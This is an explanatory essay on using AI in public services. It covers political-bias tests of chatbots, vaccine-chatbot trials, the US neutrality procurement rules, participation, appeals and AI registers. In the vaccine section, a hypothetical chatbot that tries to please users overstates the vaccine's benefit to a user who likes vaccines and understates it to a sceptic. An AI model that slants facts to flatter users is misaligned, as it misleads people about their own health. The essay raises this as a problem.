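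Counting the sides a model presents can also reward false balance. When the Post asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument in favour, and this counted towards its good result. The Decoder points out that on some of the topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights. Even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", responded half the time with only left-leaning arguments. The slant may be hard to remove, or the test may have counted some ordinary facts as left-wing.

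AI graders are a further source of doubt. Hall objects that companies should not mark their own work, and that AI judgements of slant often differ from those of Americans. Graders also differ from one another. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* compares two and finds that Claude seemed to give more weight to whether both sides got equal depth and evidence. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles by their politics. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. The paper also concludes that one left–right scale isn't enough, since a model may be moderate on tax and progressive on culture.

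None of these tests covers the questions a particular public service will get. A health service could write its own pairs of questions, such as "Why do some parents decline the flu vaccine?" and "Why do some parents choose it?" It could then ask vaccinated and unvaccinated people to rate both answers without knowing how the other group rated them.

### Trials of chatbots that discuss vaccines

Several research teams have tested whether a chatbot can persuade hesitant people to accept a vaccine. For *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada. As far as the parents knew, their children had not been vaccinated against HPV, a virus that causes cervical and other cancers. The researchers randomly assigned the parents to four groups. One group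 received nothing, another read official health information for at least three minutes, and the other two talked for at least three minutes to a chatbot that had been instructed to encourage vaccination and told each parent's main objection. The chatbot wrote messages of normal length for one of these two groups and short messages for the other.

Immediately afterwards, parents in all three active groups were more willing to vaccinate than those who had received nothing. The official text raised intentions by 0.53 standard deviations, the wordier chatbot by 0.48 and the brief one by 0.33. After 45 days, only the text still had an effect, of 0.17 standard deviations. None of the three increased the number of children reported by their parents as vaccinated. The researchers caution that they recruited slightly fewer people than planned and that 45 days may be too short to arrange an appointment.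 Parents also abandoned the chatbots more often than the text. Of the 648 parents assigned to a chatbot, 72 started the session but didn't finish it, compared with 9 of the 325 assigned to the text.

*Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents' HPV Vaccine Intent* reports a larger trial with a similar result. It involved 7,368 Americans who had unvaccinated children or no children yet. On a scale of 0 to 100, talking to a chatbot about the vaccine raised their intention to vaccinate a son by 9.7 points more than talking to it about something else. An official brochure raised it by 8.0 points, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. A second AI model checked the chatbot's 15,559 claims and judged 0.4% of them, or about 60, medically wrong. Both trials used models that are now well out of date, so newer ones might persuade more people.

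A trial in China did find an effect on parents' behavior. In *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave the parents of girls in 90 school classes access to a chatbot for two weeks, while parents in another 90 classes got only the usual local health promotion. Of the 1,294 parents in the chatbot group, 7.1% had their daughter vaccinated or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% of the 1,377 parents in the comparison group. Most of these were bookings, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group had received the vaccine by the end of the trial.

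The chatbot had no significant effect on parents' willingness to vaccinate or their confidence in the vaccine. But about three-quarters of them were already willing, and in most of China families pay for this vaccine themselves. Parents asked most often about safety, then about eligible ages, and many asked about prices and appointments. Almost half of the chatbot group consulted a health professional, compared with 18% of the other group. The chatbot may have done more to help willing parents act than to change sceptical parents' minds. The trial can't show whether a good leaflet would have done as well, because the comparison group didn't get one.

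Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of a Theory- and Evidence-Based, Motivational Interviewing–Oriented Artificial Intelligence Digital Assistant*, studied 177 adults in Hong Kong who had refused a COVID-19 vaccine or accepted one only under pressure. Half spent five weeks on an online course with a chatbot that encouraged them to reflect on their doubts, and the rest received links to government websites. The course did not reduce hesitancy, the main outcome, significantly more than the links did. It did increase people's stated readiness to be vaccinated and their trust in the government. However, one of its five modules was about the government's efforts against COVID-19, so the gain in trust may be only an effect of favourable publicity.

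A health service could reasonably conclude that a chatbot should supplement its leaflets, and that helping people book appointments may achieve more than arguing with them. The service should also be open about the chatbot's purpose, because people may assume that a public chatbot is there to inform them and could feel tricked if they learn that it was instructed to change their minds. If the service recommends a vaccine, the chatbot can say so, give the reasons, and then answer any questions.

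### One vaccine question from two people

Ana and Ben, both healthy 40-year-olds, ask a health service's chatbot, "Should I get the winter vaccine?" Ana had one last year and Ben has never had one. The figures in this example are invented. Over the winter, 10 in 100 people like Ben catch the illness without the vaccine, and 6 in 100 catch it with the vaccine. Last year's dose still gives Ana some protection, so her risk is 8 in 100 without a new dose and 6 in 100 with one. The vaccine gives about 30 in 100 people a sore arm and one in a million a severe allergic reaction. It can't cause the illness. Researchers disagree about whether it stops people from infecting others.

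| Part of the answer | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | 30 in 100 get a sore arm; one in a million has a severe reaction | The same |
| Uncertainty | It may or may not protect other people | The same |
| Official advice | The service recommends it to all adults | The same |
| Personal benefit | Risk falls from 8 to 6 in 100 | Risk falls from 10 to 6 in 100 |
| Concern addressed | Whether she needs it again so soon | Whether it could make him ill |
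| Tone | Brief, since she knows the routine | Patient, with time for follow-up questions |
| Practical options | The nearest evening appointment | A talk with a nurse first, or advice on avoiding infection without the vaccine |

The vaccine would benefit Ana and Ben differently because they have different medical histories, but the chatbot should use the same evidence to work out each person's benefit. The vaccine does less for Ana, who likes vaccines, than for Ben, who doesn't. A chatbot that tried to please them would tell Ana the vaccine helps her more than it does, and tell Ben it helps him less.

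The chatbot should also present the numbers for benefits and harms in the same way. "Cuts your risk by 40%" and "four fewer cases in every 100 people" both describe Ben's benefit, but the first sounds much larger. If the chatbot used percentages like that for benefits and "one in a million" for harms, the answer would be slanted even though every figure was true.

If Ben says he has heard that the vaccine gives people the illness, the chatbot should say plainly that it doesn't. It can treat his belief as an understandable mistake by adding that many people catch something in winter, so some will fall ill soon after a vaccination by coincidence. If he asks whether he ought to have the vaccine for his neighbours' sake, the chatbot can instead set out what people on each side think, including how the uncertainty about infecting others affects the question, and leave the decision to him.

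It should ask people what worries them rather than infer it from their vaccination record, since Ben may have no objection to vaccines and simply work nights. Some evidence suggests that the manner of the conversation matters. *A field test of empathetic refutational and motivational interviewing* reports that Romanian family doctors talked to 334 hesitant patients. Patients whose doctors had trained in correcting false beliefs with empathy became more positive about vaccines, while those whose doctors had trained in drawing out patients' own motives booked more appointments. These results may not apply to chatbots. In Sehgal and colleagues' trial, the chatbot conversations that focused most on personal empathy were associated with lower intentions to vaccinate, perhaps because the chatbot gave more empathetic replies to the most doubtful parents.

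Testers can check that the facts stay the same by sending the question many times with different invented histories and listing every medical claim in the replies. If a claim appears in Ana's answer but not in Ben's, there should be a medical reason.

### The American rules on ideological neutrality

The US federal government now requires the language models it buys to be neutral. President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on 23 July 2025, set two principles. Under *truth-seeking*, models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under *ideological neutrality*, they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

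In the memo *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, turned these principles into instructions for agencies. Every new contract for a language model must require compliance with the principles. Sellers must provide at least a policy on acceptable use, a summary of how the model works and how it performed in tests, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. Agencies can ask for more, such as the results of tests with paired political questions, especially for models that the public will use. They can end a contract if the seller refuses to correct a violation. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where feasible.

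Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) followed in May. On 20 October, the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language, according to Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026). The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has drafted stricter terms that would require companies to prove compliance and submit to government testing, according to 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026).

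Supporters can make a good case for such rules. Americans of every party pay for federal services and often have to use them, so they can reasonably expect those services, like civil servants, not to take sides. The study by Westwood and his co-authors suggests that the slant is not just a Republican complaint, since Democrats saw it too, and that a simple instruction can reduce it. According to the order, as quoted by MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) principles lead to "the suppression or distortion of factual information".

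Critics reply that the order is itself partisan. It gives DEI as its example of an ideological dogma, and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said DEI was its main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025). The budget office's memo leaves DEI out of its version of the neutrality principle, and Axios thought the memo read more like the rules for any high-risk contract. Schaul writes that the order made Democrats fear AI would start tilting to the right. Brookings, a think tank, gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that, apart from Grok, they had changed little in response to the new politics in Washington. But it warned that pressure on companies to please the administration would fundamentally undermine trust.

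Others doubt that the rules will work. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Hall notes that the administration has not explained how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid censorship. The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft and OpenAI, objects that the draft contract terms rely on vague standards and that no language model can be perfectly accurate. It wants the terms to require only "commercially reasonable efforts". That would protect companies from losing a contract over one bad answer, but it would also make it harder for an agency to act against a persistently slanted model.

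The two principles fit the three kinds of question quite well, since they call for truth about facts, candour about uncertainty and neutrality about values. But they leave open who decides which kind a question is. If officials and scientists disagree about whether a vaccine is safe, a company that wants to keep its contract has a reason to call the evidence contested. To protect its chatbot from this, an agency could specify in the contract, before any dispute arises, how it will decide that a medical fact is settled. The memo would allow such a clause but doesn't require one, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

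## Giving the affected groups a say in the decision

Someone has to decide which facts a public chatbot treats as settled, and how much trouble a benefits screener may cause one group to spare another. However carefully they choose, some people will be worse off than under a different rule, and those people may refuse to accept the decision.

Suppose a benefits office serves 900 people with steady earnings and 100 with irregular earnings. Its screener makes too many mistakes about irregular earnings, so the office tells those 100 people to upload their payslips every fortnight. Their payments become more accurate, but the uploading takes them hours. They could agree that the rule is sensible and still ask what gives the office the right to impose it on them.

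### What could make a decision legitimate to the people it goes against

According to the social psychologist Tom Tyler's theory of *procedural justice*, people are more willing to accept an unwelcome decision if they think the authority reached it fairly. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026) quotes Tyler as writing that authorities must make clear that they "have listened to and considered the arguments made". The office could do this by holding a hearing and then answering each objection. Publishing its data and code would not be a substitute. The same paper cites research showing that such openness does not create trust by itself, and that explanations matter most to people harmed by a decision.

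Tyler's theory is about what leads people to accept a decision, whereas philosophers ask what would give them good reason to accept it. Rawls held that people who exercise political power owe citizens reasons they could accept as free and equal persons. An office might meet this test by explaining that fortnightly payslips stop it from overpaying people and then demanding the money back, but it would not meet it by saying, even politely, that people with odd jobs tend to cheat. Rawls was writing about constitutions and basic justice, so applying his test to an office rule stretches it.

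Jürgen Habermas thought the people affected by a decision should test the reasons for it in real discussion, rather than leave officials to imagine what they could accept. But discussion often ends in disagreement, and Thomas Christiano argues that the fair response is to give everyone an equal vote. The losers then have a reason to comply, because ignoring the result would mean treating their own judgement as worth more than other people's. Philip Pettit replies that a minority can lose every vote, so people also need a real chance to challenge a decision in front of a body that might overturn it.

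Suppose parliament approves the payslip rule after a debate in which nobody with irregular earnings spoke. Christiano would normally treat the vote as settling the matter, provided the rule respects everyone's basic rights. Habermas would object that the debate left out the people who knew most about the burden. Pettit would ask whether those people can challenge the rule before a tribunal that sometimes rules against the ministry. As Tyler predicts, a courteous hearing might satisfy many of them even if the office never meant to change anything, but Pettit would say the office still had unchecked power over them.

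### A vaccine plan that put prisoners first

In spring 2021, Germany did not have enough COVID-19 vaccine for everyone, and an expert commission called STIKO recommended who should get it first. *Using automated decision-making (ADM) to allocate COVID-19 vaccinations* (Lünich and Kieslich, 2021) used this situation to test whether trust in a decision-maker helps people accept a decision they dislike, surveying 1,602 people from a German online panel.

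1. People rated how much they liked the idea of early vaccination for various groups, on a scale from 1 to 5. Teachers averaged 4.31 and prisoners 2.09.
2. They answered questions about their trust in the decision-maker.
3. Each person read one of four versions of a plan, chosen at random. Either a computer system or STIKO had drawn it up, and it put either teachers or prisoners first.
4. They rated the plan's legitimacy by saying how far they accepted it, agreed with it, were satisfied with it and recognised it.

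People rated the plan 0.66 points lower when it put prisoners first. The researchers had expected this gap to be smaller among people who trusted the decision-maker. But each extra point of trust narrowed it by an estimated 0.02 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The result was similar for the computer system and the commission.

Trust could still have made both plans more acceptable. Suppose trusting people rate the teachers' plan 4 and the prisoners' plan 3.3, while distrustful people rate them 3 and 2.3. Trust would have raised both ratings by one point but left the gap between the plans at 0.7. In the experiment, trust did not offset dislike of the favoured group. A health service therefore can't count on its good reputation to make an unpopular priority as acceptable as a popular one.

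The measure of legitimacy somewhat exaggerates the problem, because it would give a low score to someone who loses an election and is thoroughly dissatisfied with the result, but still accepts it. The survey also mostly recorded the opinions of onlookers, since few members of an online panel are prisoners or teachers. Lünich and Kieslich suggest testing whether a convincing explanation would help. There was a strong case for vaccinating prisoners early, because they were at high risk from the virus.

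### Whether people prefer officials or software

In 2019, Starke and Lünich compared three ways of dividing up the European Union's annual budget: politicians deciding alone, AI deciding alone, and AI making proposals that politicians then approved. Each of the 572 German participants read about one of these and rated it from 1 to 5. The table shows how ratings of the two arrangements with AI differed from ratings of politicians deciding alone.

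| What people rated | AI proposes, politicians approve | AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to have a say | 0.26 lower | 0.49 lower |
| Fairness of the process | No significant difference | 0.35 lower |
| Likelihood of reaching the budget's goals | No significant difference | 0.22 lower |
| Acceptance of the decision | No significant difference | 0.35 lower |

Keeping politicians in charge removed most of the objection to AI, but people still thought that using AI gave citizens less of a say. They already rated citizens' say low when politicians decided alone, at only 1.90.

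Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026), in *With AI through the energy crisis*, asked 1,205 Germans about choosing sites for wind farms. In one version of the process, a citizens' council selected the sites; in the other, AI selected them using technical data and data on how far local people accepted wind power. A public authority made the final decision in both. The council scored 0.23 points higher for giving people a say, but the study detected no difference in the perceived fairness of the process or in acceptance of the decision. Both versions took account of local opinion, but the researchers think the gap may exist because the council let people argue in public, while the AI used their opinions as data.

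People's opinion of wind power mattered much more. Each extra point of support for it was associated with a 0.88-point rise in acceptance of the decision and a 0.48-point rise in how fair and appropriate the process seemed. This is a correlation, but it fits the vaccine result. People who like an outcome tend to approve of the procedure that produced it, so an office that asks only those who got the outcome they wanted will get an overly favorable view of how fair its procedure was.

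Whether people prefer software to an official also depends on who the official is. Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, showed 394 Americans an invented news story about a town choosing between a police officer and a red-light camera for a dangerous junction. Half saw a photograph of two Black officers, and half saw a photograph of two White officers. Among Black respondents, 43% preferred the camera when the officers were Black and 59% when they were White, according to Université Laval's summary of the study, *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*. Black respondents were also more likely to list the risk of being searched as a main concern when the officers were White (36%, compared with 16%). White respondents' answers did not differ significantly between the photographs. Only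 116 respondents were Black, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The results were slightly different for welfare benefits. Gaozhao, Wright and Gainey (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, had people choose between human and AI reviewers for applications. Respondents of all races tended to prefer a Black female official with several years of training over AI. When no Black official was available, Black respondents had no clear preference between AI and the other officials. Respondents expected AI to be more efficient but less equitable to applicants. If an office's staff come mostly from one group, its software may therefore be popular with everyone else, but that popularity would reflect their views of the staff as much as their views of the software.

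People also disagree about whether a system should favour disadvantaged groups. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) found that people of all political leanings approved of algorithms that ignore group membership and condemned those that favour the privileged. But liberals and racial minorities liked algorithms that favour the marginalised as much as neutral ones, while conservatives and members of the racial majority disliked them as much as algorithms that favour the privileged. Much of the disagreement was about which groups, if any, are marginalised. An office that plans to give one group extra help should therefore show everyone else its evidence that the group is at a disadvantage, since saying that the group deserves more will persuade only people who already think so.

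In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), participants gave interviews, voted on proposals or did both. Their willingness to abide by an outcome depended less on whether they agreed with it than on whether it seemed justified and transparent. Some wanted to see how others had voted, and one asked for a sentence or two about why a proposal had failed. But another said, "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy". Good procedure seems to help some people on the losing side accept a result, but it can't be expected to work for all of them.

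### When the public accepts an unfair rule

If an office used public acceptance as its only test, it could treat unpopular groups badly. Germans would probably have accepted a plan that vaccinated prisoners last, however high the infection rate in prisons. The Dutch parliament passed the benefits law that ruined thousands of honest parents, so democratic approval did not protect them either.

An office can check for this by borrowing the design of the vaccine experiment. The office describes the same rule to two random halves of a survey sample, changing only the group that the rule burdens. Suppose 70% accept two extra weeks of checks for former prisoners, but only 40% accept them for nurses. Unless the office has evidence that former prisoners' claims need more checking, it should conclude that much of the support comes from dislike of the group. It should then justify the rule in some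 other way or drop it.

A rule can sometimes be right but unpopular, as vaccinating prisoners early may have been. In that case, the office can explain its reasons and accept a low score.

### Who decides whether a risk is acceptable

One way to protect unpopular groups is to rely on experts instead of public opinion, and the European Union's AI Act leans this way. Laux and colleagues found that the 2021 draft equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk, and they object that it mostly left developers to decide what was acceptable. An engineer can estimate that a screening system will refuse one in 50 entitled claimants, but whether claimants should have to accept that error rate is a question of values, which the engineer has no special authority to answer.

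Laux and colleagues also doubt that the EU's AI Act can achieve its aim of making people trust AI enough to use it more. Studies find that people who trust regulators also tend to accept the risks of a technology, but it's unclear which causes which. If trust comes first, official approval will reassure only people who already trust the Act. If acceptance comes first, trust will depend on citizens' own view of AI and its results, which may be very different from the experts' view. The draft Act defined roles for companies that supply AI and organisations that use it, but gave none to the people the AI makes decisions about. Laux and colleagues argue that institutions have to keep earning the description "trustworthy" through checks, communication and accountability, so it makes little sense to award it before a product goes on sale.

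Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, reach a similar conclusion through Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become who they are through their relationships with others. They describe trust as a moral relationship that grows when developers work with a community for a long time and treat it with respect, whereas a company can satisfy a checklist without meeting the people its system affects.

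Still, there is a good case for relying on experts. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, point out that most people can't assess an AI system and often don't know when they are dealing with one. Nobody has time to study every system that affects them, any more than they can inspect every restaurant kitchen. People need qualified auditors with access to proper documentation and the power to punish failures. Knowles and Richards think that public explanations of how a system works could reduce trust, by suggesting that citizens are expected to check it themselves. They still want people to be able to challenge systems in court.

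Knowles later co-wrote the 2023 paper that criticised experts for their "view-from-the-top". The two arguments are compatible if experts and affected groups answer different questions. Experts are better at measuring how often the screener is wrong, but claimants know more about what a wrong refusal does to a household and should have a say in how many wrong refusals are tolerable. Laux and colleagues cite political theorists who likewise argue that knowing less about a technology is no reason to have less political power over it.

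The final Act, which became law in 2024, keeps the draft's basic approach. Developers must reduce the risks of a high-risk system to a level they judge acceptable, and the developer of a benefits screener assesses its own compliance. But the final Act adds protections for the people affected. Before first using such a system, a public body must assess how it could harm the fundamental rights of particular groups. The preamble suggests involving representatives of affected groups in this assessment, but the Act does not require it. People can also complain to a regulator and, for some decisions, demand an explanation. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for systems like benefits screeners.

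### Four ways to take part

Involving the people affected by a system can improve the system as well as its legitimacy. Lünich and Kieslich describe two vaccine algorithms that went wrong in ways the people affected could easily have predicted. At Stanford's medical centre, an algorithm gave weight to employees' ages but ignored whether they treated COVID-19 patients. As a result, few frontline doctors were among the first to get the vaccine. In Bavaria, booking software put the oldest people first but gave eligible people under 80, such as medical staff, a random "age" between 80 and 100, so someone who really was 80 ended up behind nearly all of them.

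Methods of participation differ in who takes part and how much power they have.

| Method | Who takes part | What power they have |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Anyone who chooses to respond | To be heard; the public body decides |
| Citizens' panel | A small group chosen by lot to resemble the population | To recommend, after hearing evidence |
| Council with a veto | Members chosen by the affected group | To block a decision |
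| Trusted intermediary | A charity, union or doctor that the group already relies on | To negotiate, publicise problems or go to court |

A *consultation* is cheap and open to everybody, but it often changes details and not the main decision. When England cancelled its school exams in 2020, the regulator, Ofqual, consulted the public on how to award grades and received over 12,000 responses. After reading them, it dropped its proposal to leave out pupils who were taking an exam a year or more early, but it kept its plan to adjust teachers' grades with a statistical formula. Respondents could comment on the principle, but they could not see what the formula would do to their own grades. That August, the formula lowered almost 40% of the A-level grades that teachers had proposed, pupils protested, and the government abandoned it within days. *Why public legitimacy for AI in the public sector*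 (Parker, 2025) reports that the protests also led officials to shelve several other AI projects in education.

Members of a *citizens' panel* have time to learn about a problem and change their minds. In 2019, Britain's data protection regulator and a group of health researchers held two five-day citizens' juries with a total of 36 members. The juries compared very accurate AI systems that could not explain their decisions with less accurate ones that could. For diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients, most jurors preferred accuracy. For recruitment and criminal justice, they put more weight on explanations. The regulator's guidance, published the following year, therefore advises organisations to fit their explanations to the setting. The juries shaped this general advice but had no power over any particular system.

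A *veto* gives the affected group the most power, but public services rarely grant one. The clearest examples come from related fields. German employers need the agreement of the elected works council before they introduce technology that can monitor staff. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation board decides. A council can use this power to demand changes, such as a ban on using the data to judge individual performance. In Ontario, Canada, the research institute ICES can link health records to a register of First Nations people. Under an agreement with the Chiefs of Ontario, researchers need approval from a First Nations committee before they use the linked data, which gives First Nations people a say in what researchers may study.

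*Trusted intermediaries* suit people who have no time for meetings or are afraid to complain. Britain's Universal Credit system bases each month's benefit on the wages a claimant received that month. When an employer paid a day or two early because payday fell on a weekend, the software could count two months' wages in one month and none in the next, which left some working parents hundreds of pounds worse off over a year. Four single mothers took the government to court, three of them with lawyers from the charity Child Poverty Action Group. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that it was irrational not to fix the problem, and the government changed the rules so that officials could move a wage payment to the correct month. One claimant phoning a helpline could not have achieved this, but the charity had specialist lawyers and knew from its advice work that many people had the same problem.

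People who have no say in a decision may opt out if they are allowed to. Parker reports that three million people in Britain opted out of sharing their health data after a backlash against a plan to collect more of it from family doctors. The government postponed the plan in 2021 and promised changes, including letting patients who opted out later have their data deleted. The patients forced a change of design, but the health service lost data that could have helped its research. Those who opted out may also differ from those who did not, so a model trained on the remaining records could work less well for them.

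### How participation fails

*Token consultation* happens when a public body has already decided. In 2018 New York City set up a task force to recommend rules for the automated systems its agencies used. Members complained that the city would not give them a list of those systems, and the final report in 2019 contained only general recommendations. Sometimes people take part fully and are still overruled, as when Amsterdam piloted a welfare-fraud model that its participation council had opposed. A public body is entitled to disagree with the people it consults, but it should tell them at the start which parts of the plan they can change. Afterwards it can publish each objection with its reply and any change it made. Amugongo and colleagues also recommend recording whom developers consulted and how those people's values were incorporated into the system.

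Unrepresentative spokespeople are hard to recognise because the people who volunteer are often articulate and well organised. The American charity Autism Speaks campaigned for ten years before it had any openly autistic board members, and many autistic people objected to its claim to speak for them. Random selection avoids this problem but can miss small groups. If a tenth of claimants have irregular earnings, a random panel of 20 has about a one in eight chance of including none of them. An office can reserve places for a group, pay people for their time and hold meetings when shift workers can come. It should also ask other members of the group whether what the spokespeople say matches their own experience.

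*Majorities can outvote the people affected*, even when every vote counts equally. Suppose the benefits office lets all 1,000 claimants choose between two ways of checking earnings. Fortnightly payslips would take the 100 people with irregular earnings 20 hours a year each. A new form would take all 1,000 claimants one hour a year each. If everybody votes to save their own time, payslips win by 900 votes to 100, although they take 2,000 hours a year in total and the form takes only 1,000. Similarly, in 2009, 57.5% of Swiss voters supported a ban on building minarets. The ban affected a small Muslim minority, many of whom could not vote because they were not citizens.

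One remedy is to give more votes to the people with more at stake. A charity in Pittsburgh, 412 Food Rescue, worked with researchers on an algorithm that decides which organisations receive donated food. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of their own priorities, which was used to cast their votes on every donation. The participants decided how many votes each group should get, and gave recipients more than donors. When the researchers tried the algorithm on past donations, it sent more food to poor areas than the staff had, without making the journeys much longer. This worked partly because everyone wanted the food to reach people who needed it. It would be harder to get taxpayers and claimants to agree on how many votes each should have.

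A veto protects a minority more reliably, but it can also let a few people block something that would help many. With a veto over everything, the 100 could reject a change that took an hour of their time each and saved the other 900 people 20 hours each. Several vetoes make any change difficult. If five groups each approve 80% of proposals, independently of one another, only about a third of proposals will pass. This favours people who are happy with the present system over those it is failing. It therefore makes sense to limit a veto to burdens that fall mainly on the group holding it, such as how often people with irregular earnings must send in payslips. An independent body could settle any deadlock.

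The timing of consultation can matter as much as formal power. If the office consults claimants after signing a five-year contract for the screener, even a council with a veto may hesitate to cancel it, because that would waste money meant for benefits. If the office asks claimants before writing the specification, they might point out that employers already report most of these earnings to the tax authority. The office could then ask suppliers for software that uses those reports, and most of the 100 might never have to upload a payslip.

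## Launching with alternatives, appeals and grounds for stopping

Even a screener that claimants helped to specify will get some of their cases wrong. Those claimants need another way to get the service and a way to get a bad decision overturned, and the office needs to decide in advance what would make it switch the system off.

### A second route as good as the first

If the fingerprint reader rejects the bricklayer, he could prove who he is with documents. But if that takes three weeks and a fingerprint takes a minute, he has little real alternative. Laux and colleagues make the same point about consent, which means little once a public body has stopped offering the service without AI. The alternative may also have to serve many people. *Trust‐Affording Action* (Rannisto and Vainionpää, 2025) reports that Finns have unusually high trust in their public institutions, but only 19% said in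 2024 that they trusted AI services.

A slow alternative does the most harm to the groups that use it most. Suppose an online screener decides claims in 2 days and caseworkers take 20. If 5% of better-off applicants and 40% of poor applicants need a caseworker, the average wait is 2.9 days for the better-off and 9.2 days for the poor. Poor applicants wait about three times as long, even though neither route discriminates against anyone.

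The office can check whether caseworkers serve people as well as the screener does by publishing, for each group, how many people use each route, how long they wait, and how many of those entitled to the benefit get it. People who need a caseworker often have complicated claims, so a lower success rate doesn't prove that the caseworkers are worse. The office can test that by sending the same invented applications down both routes. If the screener approves 48 of 50 eligible test applications and caseworkers approve only 40, the office needs to fix the caseworker route.

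Offices often buy screeners to save money on caseworkers, so the alternative of review by a caseworker is likely to shrink once the screener is running. An office can protect this alternative by paying a provisional benefit to anyone who waits longer than the screener normally takes, which makes delay expensive for the office too. The office also benefits from keeping its caseworkers, because without them to take over, it couldn't easily withdraw the screener even if monitoring showed that it should.

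Some dishonest applicants might choose a caseworker to avoid the software. Caseworkers should therefore check the same facts by other means, but applicants shouldn't have to explain why they chose a person.

### Appeals without money or expertise

Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group, gives an example of a mistake that an appeal ought to fix. A person's savings were once too high to qualify for a benefit but have since fallen below the limit. If the municipality has not updated its records, an algorithm will judge that person by the old figure.

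If the letter to a claimant says "Our records show savings of €12,000 on 1 March", she can see whether that is wrong and send a bank statement, which she couldn't do if it gave only her score of 0.61. She should be able to challenge the decision free of charge, by telephone or in person, with an adviser if she wants one. A different official with the power to change the result should then decide, and any benefit she already receives should continue in the meantime. Some people who aren't entitled will appeal just to keep being paid, but if the office decides appeals in two weeks, each of them gains only two weeks' money.

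The success rate of appeals is a poor test of whether people can use them, as these invented figures show.

| | Better-off applicants | Poor applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly refused | 100 | 100 |
| Appeal | 60 | 15 |
| Win | 54 | 14 |
| Appeals that succeed | 90% | 93% |
| Wrongful refusals that an appeal corrects | 54% | 14% |

Appeals correct about a quarter as many of the mistakes made about poor people as of those made about other people, even though by the usual measure they work slightly better for the poor. To calculate the last row, the office needs independent officials to re-decide a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. It should also record how long each group waits, since a family that wins after six months may already have lost its home.

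A cheaper test is to give people from each group a sample refusal containing one wrong fact, and see how many can find it and appeal without help. When several appeals succeed for the same reason, the office should search its files for other people with the same problem, including those who never appealed, and correct their cases too.

### What explanations and human oversight achieve

The evidence reviewed by Laux and colleagues is mixed on whether explaining a system makes people trust it, as offices often hope. Some research links openness to trust in government, but one test found that transparency had a negative effect, and in an American experiment on forecasting crime and world events, an algorithm's transparency made little difference. Explanations may help least on politically heated questions, where people are likely to distrust the explanation too. Laux and colleagues caution against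 concluding that secrecy works better. The woman whose savings record is outdated needs an explanation so that she can correct the record, even if the explanation lowers her opinion of the office.

Telling people that a human is involved has a more consistent effect. In a Japanese study that the same review describes, people were more likely to trust a nursing-care plan prepared with AI if they were assured that a human was still part of the decision. Biały and colleagues describe a 2023 Belgian experiment suggesting that human involvement and a way to appeal could both improve people's view of public AI.

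However, the people in the Japanese study were responding to an assurance, which an office can give even if its staff never change anything. Laux and colleagues warn that trust could be "gameable" in this way. Human involvement can also make results worse. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants chose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another person. Letting them adjust the recommendation made them 7 percentage points more likely to choose the algorithm but reduced accuracy. They also followed algorithms' recommendations more closely than people's, although the recommendations were almost identical.

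An office should therefore test whether its reviewers catch errors. If officials overrule the screener in 2 cases out of 1,000, the screener may be excellent or the officials may be approving everything. To find out, the office can add 50 claims with recommendations it knows are wrong to their normal work. Catching 45 of them would give the public good reason to be reassured by the officials' involvement. If they catch only 5, the office should stop promoting human review as a safeguard and give the officials more time, better information or more freedom to disagree.

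### What Canada's AI register leaves out

Many governments now publish registers of the AI systems they use. Canada released its first federal register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 organisations. *Bureaucratic Silences* examined all the entries and found that they mostly describe what the technology does and how much work it should save. About a quarter don't specify what data the system uses. Few describe how staff learn to interpret the results or recognise a failure, and many don't mention that the system could be wrong.

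One entry covers a border agency tool called Fuzzy Search, which helps flag high-risk travellers and goods. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. The entry includes almost no detail on how officers review the tool's flags, so a traveller can't tell whether officers may ignore a flag or whether it automatically triggers extra screening.

Chinook, software that immigration staff use to process visa applications, is not listed by name, although it has attracted wide public concern. It may be listed under another name, but an applicant who had read about Chinook in the news would not find it. Canada also requires departments to publish impact assessments for automated decision systems. Another study cited in the paper found public assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

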